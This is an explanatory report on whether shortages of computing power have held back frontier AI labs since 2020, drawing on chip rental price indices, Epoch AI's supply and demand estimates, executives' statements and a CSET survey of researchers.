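# Has a shortage of computing power held back frontier AI since 2020?

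## What it means for computing power to limit AI progress

Companies train modern artificial intelligence (AI) models by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and they need similar chips every time somebody uses the finished model. The industry calls this computing power *compute*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on proposals to slow AI development, defines it as the chips together with the data centres and electricity that run them. Chips and the computing time to run them make up 54 to 62 per cent of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute.

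Frontier labs are companies that train models at or near the best available capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Leaders at most of the major AI companies have said publicly that they want to buy more chips than they can get. These statements don't establish whether the shortage has slowed AI progress. A lab with too few chips might train its next model later than it wanted to, or it might train on schedule and turn customers away, in which case it would lose sales but AI progress would continue as before. Outsiders have little evidence on this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which deals with how governments could monitor AI research, notes that the extent to which compute holds that research back "is not publicly established".

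Computing power is measured in three main ways. Researchers count individual calculations, such as multiplications, as floating-point operations (FLOP). They count a company's hardware in chips, usually after converting every type into its equivalent in H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2022 to 2024. They measure data centres by the electrical power they draw. OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its capacity in power terms over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists that capacity as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the fleet grew even faster in H100-equivalents, from roughly 100,000 to 1.7 million. OpenAI's computing power therefore roughly quadrupled each year, even if the company was short of it. In debates about AI progress, a "shortage" nearly always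 means that a lab had less computing power than it wanted, and almost never that its supply had shrunk.

### Training runs, experiments and inference

A lab divides its compute among three main uses. A *training run* is the single large computation that produces a model. *Experiments* are smaller runs that researchers use to look for better methods. *Inference*, or serving, is running a finished model, mostly to answer users. Training runs and experiments together make up a lab's R&D compute. Safety research also needs chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of frontier development, gives safety research a separate share because any chip moved into capability research has to come from serving customers or from safety work.

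*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that training the models they released made up 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, and 12.3 and 22.6 per cent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The sample is only three companies, and the error bars are wide. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending.

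The OpenAI figure also depends on a guess. Press reports put its 2024 research compute at $1 billion, with the cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion for research and $5 billion for R&D as a whole. Assuming three years would raise the R&D total to $6 billion and lower the final runs' share to about 8 per cent, which would not change the conclusion.

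A lab that runs short of computing power can protect its largest training run by cutting experiments, and outsiders would not notice for some time. The size of that run is therefore a poor measure of whether the lab is short of compute. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

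OpenAI spent about $2 billion on computing power for inference in 2024 and $5 billion on computing power for R&D. In 2025, each took roughly half of the total, but R&D spending still grew even as its share fell. Epoch AI estimated that if growth in labs' total computing power slowed, they could keep enlarging training runs at the old pace for another one or two years by giving training a larger share.

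### Why labs want more

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that the prediction errors of language models fell along a smooth curve as they increased model size, training data and compute. These patterns, known as scaling laws, let a lab estimate how much a bigger run would reduce errors before paying for it. Confidence in them has wavered since. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions the headlines of late 2024 that declared scaling dead, and the disappointment with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication he believed that OpenAI itself had rated GPT-4.5, a very large model, below a smaller Anthropic model at coding.

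GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train. The largest training run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That is 25 times as much in a little over two years, or about fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, for a total increase of about 10,000 times. The recent part of that trend is uncertain because Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025, and larger runs may well have happened since without being made public.

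The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Frontier labs can grow their computing power faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the top five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they have had room to expand. But their share can't grow indefinitely. If two labs together hold 20 per cent of the total and their share grows by a third each year, they will hold 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five.

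Producing more chips takes time because the work passes through a handful of companies. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others design the chips. TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all of them, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits next to the processor, and TSMC joins memory and processor in a step called advanced packaging. Memory and packaging were the bottlenecks in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of each, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor wafers. The finished chips also need a building and a grid connection, since each draws around 1,000 watts. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

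### Two senses of "binding"

Economists say that a constraint binds when it stops somebody from doing what they would otherwise choose. With compute, two different limits can do this. Let a lab have *M* dollars, let a chip cost *p* dollars a year, and let suppliers have *N* chips to offer. If the lab takes *K* chips and spends *S* on everything else, then

- *pK* + *S* ≤ *M* (money), and
- *K* ≤ *N* (supply).

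In the weak sense, compute limits progress whenever one more chip, however the lab got it, would speed up progress. This is true of nearly any useful input, so a lab that has spent all its money is limited in this sense by researchers, data and electricity as well as chips. In the strong sense, the limit is the supply of chips, not the lab's budget. The lab has bought all *N* chips available, still has money, and would buy more at price *p* if anyone would sell them, so compute is rationed and not just expensive.

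Take a lab with $1 billion for compute this year, and a rent of $20,000 per chip per year, about $2.30 an hour. In an open market it rents 50,000 chips and its money is gone. Now suppose that the cloud companies have only 30,000 chips free. The lab takes them all for $600 million and has $400 million left over that buys nothing. A second billion would get it another 50,000 chips in the open market and none at all in the rationed one. The two markets also respond differently to price:

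| Rent per chip per year | Open market: chips | Money left | Only 30,000 on offer: chips | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 50,000 | $0 | 30,000 | $400 million |
| $25,000 | 40,000 | $0 | 30,000 | $250 million |
| $40,000 | 25,000 | $0 | 25,000 | $0 |

If the rent rises by 25 per cent, the lab can afford a fifth fewer chips on the open market. Under rationing, it can still rent its full 30,000 by drawing on unspent money, until the rent passes about $33,000 per chip. Above that price, the lab's budget limits how many chips it can rent.

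Real markets fall somewhere between these two, because a lab with unspent money can use it to outbid others or to pay for new production. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one. Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium. It also cites reports that major customers have offered to finance SK Hynix's new memory production lines and the ASML machines for them.

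New computing capacity takes time to obtain. Epoch roughly estimates that renting up to $30 million worth of chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands of chips takes half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Some builders are much faster (xAI built Colossus in 122 days). Still, a lab can face strict rationing this quarter even when plenty of capacity is on offer for delivery in two years.

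Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term. It reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and that investors provided nearly $50 billion of debt for the company's chips and data centres. This evidence comes from one company, though, and Google and Broadcom backed most of the debt. It also doesn't show that lenders would fund a trillion dollars. Epoch's earlier piece on lead times was more doubtful about financing at larger scales, where it expected investors to commit in steps and check the returns before each one.

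A lab can also be partly responsible for its own shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's spending discipline with OpenAI's aggressive buying. If a lab orders cautiously and demand then surges, it will find no chips available at the going price, even though it could have ordered them two years earlier. This is still rationing, but it results from the lab's bad forecast.

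### Four questions for the evidence

The evidence on compute shortages includes price data, interviews and statistical estimates, and each is easy to overinterpret. Four questions help distinguish the claims.

1. *Could the lab have bought more at the going price?* Price rises alone do not answer this. Epoch reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30 per cent in early 2026, which shows scarcity, but a rising price also means that somebody with enough money was still getting chips.
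2. *Which use ran short?* Serving is the visible one, because customers complain. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity for inference grows about 3.4-fold a year while demand for it grows about tenfold, and calls these figures highly uncertain. A shortage of this kind touches progress only if a lab covers it with chips from research.
3. *What did the lab delay or drop?* A postponed training run, a smaller model, a shelved experiment and a cap on users' requests are very different losses. Companies also have reasons to blame chips for a delay that had other causes.
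4. *Would more compute have sped up progress, or did something else set the pace?* The other candidates are data, staff, ideas, safety precautions and money.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer because it asks about something that did not happen. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list labour, data and three kinds of compute (for experiments, inference and training) as possible bottlenecks in AI research, and argue that an input holds the others back to the degree that they cannot replace it. Some researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) named limits other than computing power. Five named data, one called human time "a very key constraint on progress", and two thought the difficulty lay in telling good ideas from bad ones. The interviews were about what might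 stop AI systems from doing research on their own, so these answers are only indirect evidence about what has limited the labs in the past.

A clear yes to the fourth question leaves open how much faster AI would progress with more compute. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times as many chips would double it. On that assumption, the lab in the example, with 30,000 chips where it wanted 50,000, would still work at 77 per cent of the speed it had hoped for. The loss could be larger if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the biggest models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that in that case extra research labour, human or AI, hardly makes up for missing compute.

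## Chip shortages and rental prices, 2020–2026

Companies that need AI chips can buy them or rent them by the hour from a cloud provider. Rental prices are the most direct public sign of chip scarcity, but an imperfect one, because most large deals are private and sellers often respond to a shortage with waiting lists instead of higher prices.

### Scarcity and relief, 2020–2025

There is little evidence on prices from 2020 to 2022. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps labs find chips to rent, started its price indices in 2023. The worldwide chip shortage that began in 2020 mainly hurt carmakers, electronics firms and people who wanted graphics cards for games. It is unclear how much the shortage affected the data-centre chips that AI labs used, but demand for those was much smaller then. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in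 2023, according to Epoch AI.

In the spring of 2026, J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, told the Wall Street Journal that the shortage was unlike anything he had seen in more than five years in the business, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. That period includes 2021 and 2022, so his remark offers a rough comparison with those years. However, it relies on one executive's memory, and his company sells the computing power that is scarce.

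The first well-documented shortage came in 2023, soon after Nvidia released the H100. TSMC could make enough processors but could not package enough of them with their memory. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in September 2023 that the company could meet only about 80 per cent of its customers' packaging needs and that he expected the shortage to ease in about a year and a half. UBS analysts estimated that the wait for an H100 peaked at about eleven months and had fallen to three to four months by February 2024.

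SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives H100 rental prices from the first half of 2023 to April 2026. The table shows the range for a one-year contract (the middle half of the prices surveyed), the midpoint of that range, and the on-demand price, which a customer pays without a commitment. All prices are in dollars per chip per hour.

| Period | One-year contract | Midpoint | On demand |
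|---|---|---|---|
| First half 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 | – |
| Second half 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 2.98 | – |
| Q1 2024 | 2.50–3.10 | 2.80 | – |
| Q2 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 2.35 | 3.90 |
| Q4 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 | 2.85–3.15 |
| Q2 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 1.95 | 2.50–3.00 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 | 2.20–3.00 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 | 2.20–3.00 |
| February 2026 | 1.80–2.35 | 2.08 | sold out |
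| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 | sold out |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 | sold out |
| October 2026 | – | about 2.70 | – |

The last row is an estimate. In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that SemiAnalysis' one-year H100 rental price had risen 60 per cent in a year (reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*). Adding 60 per cent to the October 2025 midpoint gives $2.72.

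The contract price hardly moved in 2023, even though buyers were waiting most of a year for chips. They got chips by waiting rather than by paying more, so anyone who looked only at the price would have missed the worst of the shortage.

H100 rents then fell by 44 per cent between early 2023 and October 2025. Cloud companies had spare H100s and competed to keep them busy, and most people in the market expected rents to drop further as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, arrived. A lab that wanted a few thousand more H100s in 2025 could have rented them for less than the year before, so a general chip shortage is unlikely to have held back research in that period. The largest training runs, however, need tens of thousands of the newest chips wired together in one place, and those could still have been scarce.

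### The shortage of 2026

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains why chip rental prices rose in 2026 instead of continuing to fall. Memory prices, which had been climbing for several quarters, jumped in January, and server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned projects, which kept chips off the rental market. Demand was also growing faster, and by the end of February customers had taken most of the spare capacity.

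In March it was close to impossible to rent H100s, H200s or B200s (a Blackwell chip) for any length of time. SemiAnalysis tried to rent 64 older chips, a tiny order, and half of the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some were paying $14 an hour for a B200 on Amazon's spot market, which sells leftover capacity.

An index that blends SemiAnalysis' survey with prices from across the market stayed nearly flat in early 2026, at $2.82 in January, $2.83 in February and $2.80 in March, even though on-demand chips sold out in those months. Providers set on-demand prices by hand and change them only occasionally, so when demand surges, chips sell out before prices rise, and some customers can't rent them at the listed price.

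Blackwell rents rose faster. The Decoder reported that the Ornn Compute Price Index, which tracks short-term rents, put a Blackwell chip at $4.08 an hour in April, up 48 per cent from $2.75 two months before. Part of that rise was recovery from a dip. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on Ornn's data, puts the B200's first-quarter low about 23 per cent below its January price. If $2.75 was near that low, the chip rented for about $3.57 in January, and the April price was only some 14 per cent higher. The B200 rose more after April, reaching $6.75 by early September in Ornn's data, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The H100 was then at $3.28, up from $2.69 a month earlier.

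Contract terms also became stricter. In late 2025 CoreWeave, one of the largest AI cloud companies, raised prices by more than 20 per cent and began requiring smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one. By October 2026 cloud providers commonly asked for a commitment of several years and as much as 30 per cent of the contract price upfront, and some asked startups for a guarantor. These terms make a chip more expensive than its hourly price suggests. A startup that needs 100 chips for six months but has to sign for three years pays for six times the computing time it wants, unless it can sublet the rest.

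Much of the new demand came from agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps and use far more computation than a chat does. Providers measure use in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Traffic through OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, grew 2.5-fold, from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion at the end of March 2026. That is equivalent to growing six- to nine-fold in a year. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) mistakenly gives the October figure as 6 million, which would mean 2,500-fold growth. Several companies capped usage or dropped products to cope with the demand.

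Suppliers were slow to respond. *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times, compares the investment plans of the five biggest cloud companies with those of about 50 firms that make chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking and cooling equipment. The cloud companies had tripled their capital spending since 2024, to more than $750 billion, while the suppliers had raised theirs by only half. The suppliers remember past gluts and don't want idle factories. TSMC's capital spending fell from about half of its sales in 2022 to a third in 2026.

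Rental prices fell in November. On an index from Liquid Compute, a startup building an exchange for computing power, the price of the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, dropped from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* traces the drop to a new American rule. Washington restricted chip exports to four South-East Asian countries and announced limits on renting chips to Chinese firms, and data centres in the region started offering their capacity to American customers. Even after the fall, renting a B300 cost 58 per cent more than a year earlier.

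The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays the details in Chinese. An executive at a company that serves AI models said rents on some multiyear contracts had dropped by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. At a trading event for chip contracts, 59 per cent of participants were sellers and 23 per cent were buyers.

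SpaceX, xAI's owner, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Analysts at New Street Research, cited in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), thought the cut moved small customers closer to the rates that Anthropic and Google already paid and did not see it as a collapse.

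### How far apart the price measures are

Each of these indices measures something slightly different. In mid-October 2026, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions and $3.53 at the median of 36 advertised offers (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Nebius, another cloud company, had just raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50 (Asianet Newsable, *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, 2026).

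Price estimates differ more for newer chips. The data firm Silicon Data put the B200 at just under $5 in January 2026, according to the Russian report *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), while Ornn's Blackwell price a month later was $2.75. *Data Center GPU Prices* (2026), a guide by the vendor IntuitionLabs, warns that advertised, spot and multiyear prices can differ by a factor of ten.

Estimates of the rise differ too. SemiAnalysis found that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose almost 40 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026. Chinese sources put the rise at 20 to 30 per cent, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026). Two reports on the same Ornn data from October 2026 disagree about the H100's rise since January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35 per cent, and *ИИ возвращает в строй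 старые видеокарты Nvidia* gives 54. The Russian report may have confused the rise since January with the gap between actual rents and the rents one would expect from an ageing chip. Its highest and lowest figures, 143 and 9 per cent, match those Asianet Newsable gives for that gap.

All of these sources show rents rising in 2026, but the size of the rise depends on the chip, the contract and the starting month. Platts, which publishes reference prices for oil and other commodities, began publishing daily price estimates for four Nvidia chips on 4 December 2026, according to Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*. The estimates cover only spot prices so far.

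### Epoch's estimate of supply and demand

In May 2026 Epoch AI tried to measure the shortage in tokens instead of dollars, by comparing the number of tokens the world's newest chips could produce with the number people wanted.

1. Epoch imagined that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, the main Blackwell models, were running Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. There were about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power.
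2. A model first reads the whole prompt and then writes its answer one token at a time. The chips have to do arithmetic and also move data out of memory, and the slower of the two sets the pace. Arithmetic is the limit in reading, and memory in writing.
3. Providers overlap the two stages, so that processors waiting for memory can start on the next prompts. Take prompts of 8,000 tokens, answers of 1,000 tokens, and *B* users sharing a rack of 72 chips. One cycle takes 1.5*B* milliseconds or 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds, whichever is longer. The two are equal at 869 users, and beyond that number extra users add no output.
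4. Epoch compared this theory with 111 real test runs. The hardware reached about 65 per cent of its rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of its rated memory speed, which cut the output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.
5. With about 48,000 racks in the world, total capacity came to 20 billion output tokens a second. It fell to 6 billion for prompts of 25,000 tokens and to 500 million for prompts of 128,000, which long coding sessions can reach.
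6. The arithmetic capacity of installed chips grows about 3.4-fold a year and their memory speed about 4.1-fold. The slower of the two limits output in the long run, so Epoch took 3.4.

Epoch had only rough proxies for demand. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and one estimate for all providers was 5 billion. Both counts include input tokens and had been growing about tenfold a year. Among the heaviest users Epoch looked at, Meta's staff averaged around a million output tokens a day each, and Apple reportedly gave some engineers a budget that would buy about 25 million a day on Kimi. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at those rates, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

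At the end of 2025 the chips could probably still meet demand, except perhaps for the longest prompts. Epoch's forecast of a crunch is based on demand growing tenfold a year and supply growing 3.4-fold, which multiplies the ratio of demand to supply by about 2.9 each year. For prompts of 25,000 tokens, the length Epoch assumed when it converted the Meta and Apple figures, the supply of 6 billion was between 1.5 and 30 times demand. At those growth rates, demand would catch up with supply in about five months at the low end of that range and about three years at the high end.

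That range is wide, and several unknowns could widen it further. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind today's traffic are, and a small model needs far less computing power per token than Kimi K2.6. Better software reduces the computing power needed per token but also creates new uses. Apple's $300 a day is a ceiling, not what engineers spend, and most programmers may never work as Meta's staff do. The supply figure leaves out the other 60 per cent of the world's computing power and counts every Blackwell chip as if none were being used for training. The estimate supports the claim that demand for serving was outgrowing supply, as the rise in rents also suggests, but it doesn't cover research.

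### Were the labs short, or did they outbid everyone else?

The one-year H100 rental price mostly reflects shortages outside the AI labs because, according to SemiAnalysis, the customers who move that market are mainly other companies, plus large buyers adding to the capacity they already have. The labs sign four- or five-year contracts for 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 chips. In 2026 they also renewed their contracts for old H100 and H200 clusters, which kept those chips from going back on the market.

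Smaller companies had trouble renting chips. In 2025 a startup backed by the investment firm Y Combinator wanted 120 chips for a two-month training run and couldn't find a suitable contract. The Journal reported that frontier labs "soaked up the available compute" and that providers responded with tougher terms.

Many of the world's AI chips were in use outside the frontier labs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long chips take to go from sale to use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 per cent. Google and Meta owned another third, but their AI labs may have used only half of that, with the rest running services such as ad recommendations and Google's cloud business. Other chips went to smaller model developers, open models, image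 and video generation, and robotics. A lab that paid enough could take chips away from some of these uses.

Anthropic's service had been failing since mid-February 2026 under the load from Claude Code, its programming agent. In late March one of its founders went to see Elon Musk about renting capacity, and in May Anthropic and Musk's company announced a deal for Colossus 1. Anthropic's chief executive had also asked Meta for chips, but Meta had decided against it for the time being.

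xAI had capacity to offer partly because it couldn't use the site well itself. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that engineers had run into delays and mismatched chips when they tried to connect Colossus 1 to the company's other data centres. Anthropic's payments of up to $15 billion a year come to at most $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour, and to less once the second site is counted. The one-year H100 rent in April was $2.40. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that Anthropic paid up to twice the market rate or a little more.

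In these months, Anthropic seems to have outbid other buyers more than it went without chips. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, during the shortage. Between February and May, though, the company wanted chips it could pay for but couldn't get immediately, and Meta's refusal shows that a large part of the world's supply isn't for sale at any ordinary price. Anthropic was looking for more chips because it didn't have enough to serve its customers. Rental prices can't show whether research also lost chips in those weeks.

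By the end of 2026, rental prices may have been rising for frontier labs while they fell for other customers. SemiAnalysis measured a 10 per cent fall in B300 and GB300 contract prices in November, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*. Musk replied that only blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper, and that the price of large, well-connected clusters was rising significantly. He rents out such clusters, so he has an interest in saying so. If he is right, the falling published indices did not reflect the price of the computing power that frontier training runs need.

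## What executives and researchers say

Rental prices show that chips were scarce, but only people inside the companies know how the scarcity affected them. Executives discuss it in earnings calls, hearings and interviews, and researchers have answered surveys about what holds their work back. Neither group is a neutral source, because executives usually talk about chips while they are raising or spending money, and most of the researchers who answered the largest survey work at universities.

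### Statements by executives

The table lists nine occasions when a company or its executives complained or warned of a shortage. The last column is a judgement about why the speaker had an interest in mentioning it.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Statement | Use of compute | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, under oath in the US Senate | OpenAI was so short of chips that it would rather people used its products less | Serving | Showing that OpenAI doesn't try to keep users hooked |
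| May 2023 | Altman, at a private meeting with developers | The shortage made the service slow and unreliable and held up new features | Serving | Reassuring paying customers |
| July 2023 | Microsoft, annual report | Its data centres depend on the supply of AI chips, among other things | Cloud and own products | Protection against lawsuits |
| October 2024 | Altman, answering questions on Reddit | OpenAI couldn't release as much in parallel as it wanted and faced hard choices about compute | Unclear | Users were asking why the next big model was taking so long |
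| February 2025 | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, earnings call | The cloud business could grow faster with more chips and power | Cloud customers | Explaining growth and heavy spending to investors |
| October 2025 | Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, earnings call | Microsoft had been short for many quarters and would stay short until at least mid-2026 | Mainly cloud customers | Justifying more spending |
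| November 2025 | Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, staff meeting | Google couldn't offer its video generator, Veo, to more users | Serving | Explaining the spending to staff |
| January 2026 | Hood, earnings call | Azure, the cloud business, would have grown by over 40 per cent if it had received all the new chips | Cloud, in competition with Microsoft's own products and research | Investors wanted faster growth |
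| April 2026 | Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, in the Wall Street Journal | She spent much of her time hunting for compute, and OpenAI was shelving projects for lack of it | Unclear | OpenAI needs investors to pay for chips |

Most of these statements concern customers. Altman told senators about ChatGPT users, Jassy talked about companies that rent servers, and Pichai talked about a video tool. Their statements are good evidence of lost sales, but not of delayed models or experiments that never ran.

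Hood's answer in January 2026 is more informative because she described how Microsoft prioritized new chips. They went first to its own products, such as its Copilot assistants, then to its research and development teams, and Azure got what remained. Microsoft trains its own models but isn't usually counted as a frontier lab. If the labs follow a similar order, a shortage reduces their sales well before it slows their research. Hood had a reason to put it this way, since she could tell investors that Azure had grown less because the chips were put to good use elsewhere. But she was describing her own company's recent decisions to its shareholders, and she can't safely misstate those.

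In the United States, lying under oath to Congress is a crime, and shareholders can sue a company whose executives misstate important facts on an earnings call. Forecasts get more legal protection if the company labels them as forecasts and warns of the risks. Hood's October 2025 account of recent quarters therefore deserves more weight than her prediction that the shortage would last until mid-2026. The risk section of an annual report deserves little weight, because companies list almost everything that could go wrong.

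The two statements that might be about research were made in the settings with the least legal weight. Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had to divide its compute among "many great ideas", which could mean research ideas, products or both. Friar's remark is just as ambiguous. The Decoder reports only one OpenAI cancellation alongside it, that of Sora, a video app the company closed partly to free compute for coding and business products, so the compute moved from one product to others. Altman's February 2025 post that OpenAI was "out of GPUs" was about the launch of a finished model.

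These statements shouldn't all be dismissed as salesmanship. A cloud company gains when investors believe that demand exceeds supply, because slow growth then looks temporary and heavy spending looks safe. But a company that admits a shortage also warns customers that they may get poor service, and some of them leave. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, told the Journal that he preferred Anthropic's model but had switched to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept going down.

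### The GPT-4.5 team on data

In a recorded conversation with Altman in April 2025 about training GPT-4.5, an OpenAI engineer said that the company had largely worked in "a compute-constrained environment" up to and including GPT-4, and had directed its research at that constraint. Starting with GPT-4.5, the engineer said, some parts of the work were limited by data instead.

This remark is more credible than most because it ran against OpenAI's interest. Three months earlier, the company had announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, and it needed investors to believe that more chips would keep producing better models. The engineers could have blamed a shortage of chips for GPT-4.5's disappointing reception, but they did not.

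The claim is narrow, though. Developers who train a model on human writing eventually run short of good new text, and after that extra chips bring smaller gains unless the model learns more from each page. The team expected to make progress through many small improvements, of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent each, in how efficiently models learn from data. Finding those improvements takes experiments that need chips, so a lab can be short of data for its largest training run while also being short of compute for its research.

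Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, described two other limits. No single cluster had enough chips for GPT-4.5, so the team had to split the run across several clusters, which it had not done for GPT-4. A company can have this kind of local shortage even when its total supply of compute is large. Tootoonchian also thought the next tenfold increase would require better ways of handling faults, because the existing software was at the edge of what the team could manage. When a run uses enough chips, some part of the system is nearly always failing, and buying more chips makes this worse.

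### What researchers told CSET

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct survey on the subject, run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research institute at Georgetown University. CSET assembled a pool of about 31,000 people, mostly researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals and had worked at American institutions, plus about 3,900 people in AI jobs in industry. In mid-2022, 410 of them completed the survey and another 123 answered part of it, together less than 2 per cent of the pool. Two-thirds of those who finished worked at universities and 29 per cent in industry.

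The researchers asked each person about the project that had contributed most to their field in the previous five years. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the project's success, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data. These ratings can't show what was holding people back, because a project needs skilled people even when it already has plenty of them.

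A more relevant question was what respondents would spend money on first if the budget for their current project doubled. About half said they would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, roughly a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. In 2022 an academic group with money could rent as many chips as it was likely to want, so the answers reflect the expense of compute, not its availability.

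Gelles and colleagues also asked how often a lack of resources had made people change their plans over the past two years. Respondents had rejected and abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or people than because they lacked compute. They had also revised projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute, but the difference between compute and people was too small to be reliable. A lack of compute had made 76 per cent revise a project at least sometimes, but 43 per cent had never rejected a project for that reason.

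Fifty-nine per cent of respondents strongly agreed that compute had driven AI progress over the previous decade, more than for any other factor. Only 40 per cent strongly agreed that it would do so over the next decade, while the share for better algorithms rose from 31 per cent for the previous decade to 53 per cent for the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the survey closed, and labs' spending on compute has since grown enormously, so the responses look like a poor forecast of how much compute the field would use.

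CSET's summary says that researchers "are not primarily or exclusively constrained by compute access". That is a fair reading of the sample, with one large exception. People who already used the most compute worried the most about getting enough of it and were more likely to make it their top budget priority. Academics at the top of the range of compute use were the most concerned. Frontier labs are far beyond that range. The survey's highest bracket began at 500,000 chip-hours for a whole project, which a cluster of 25,000 chips would use in 20 hours.

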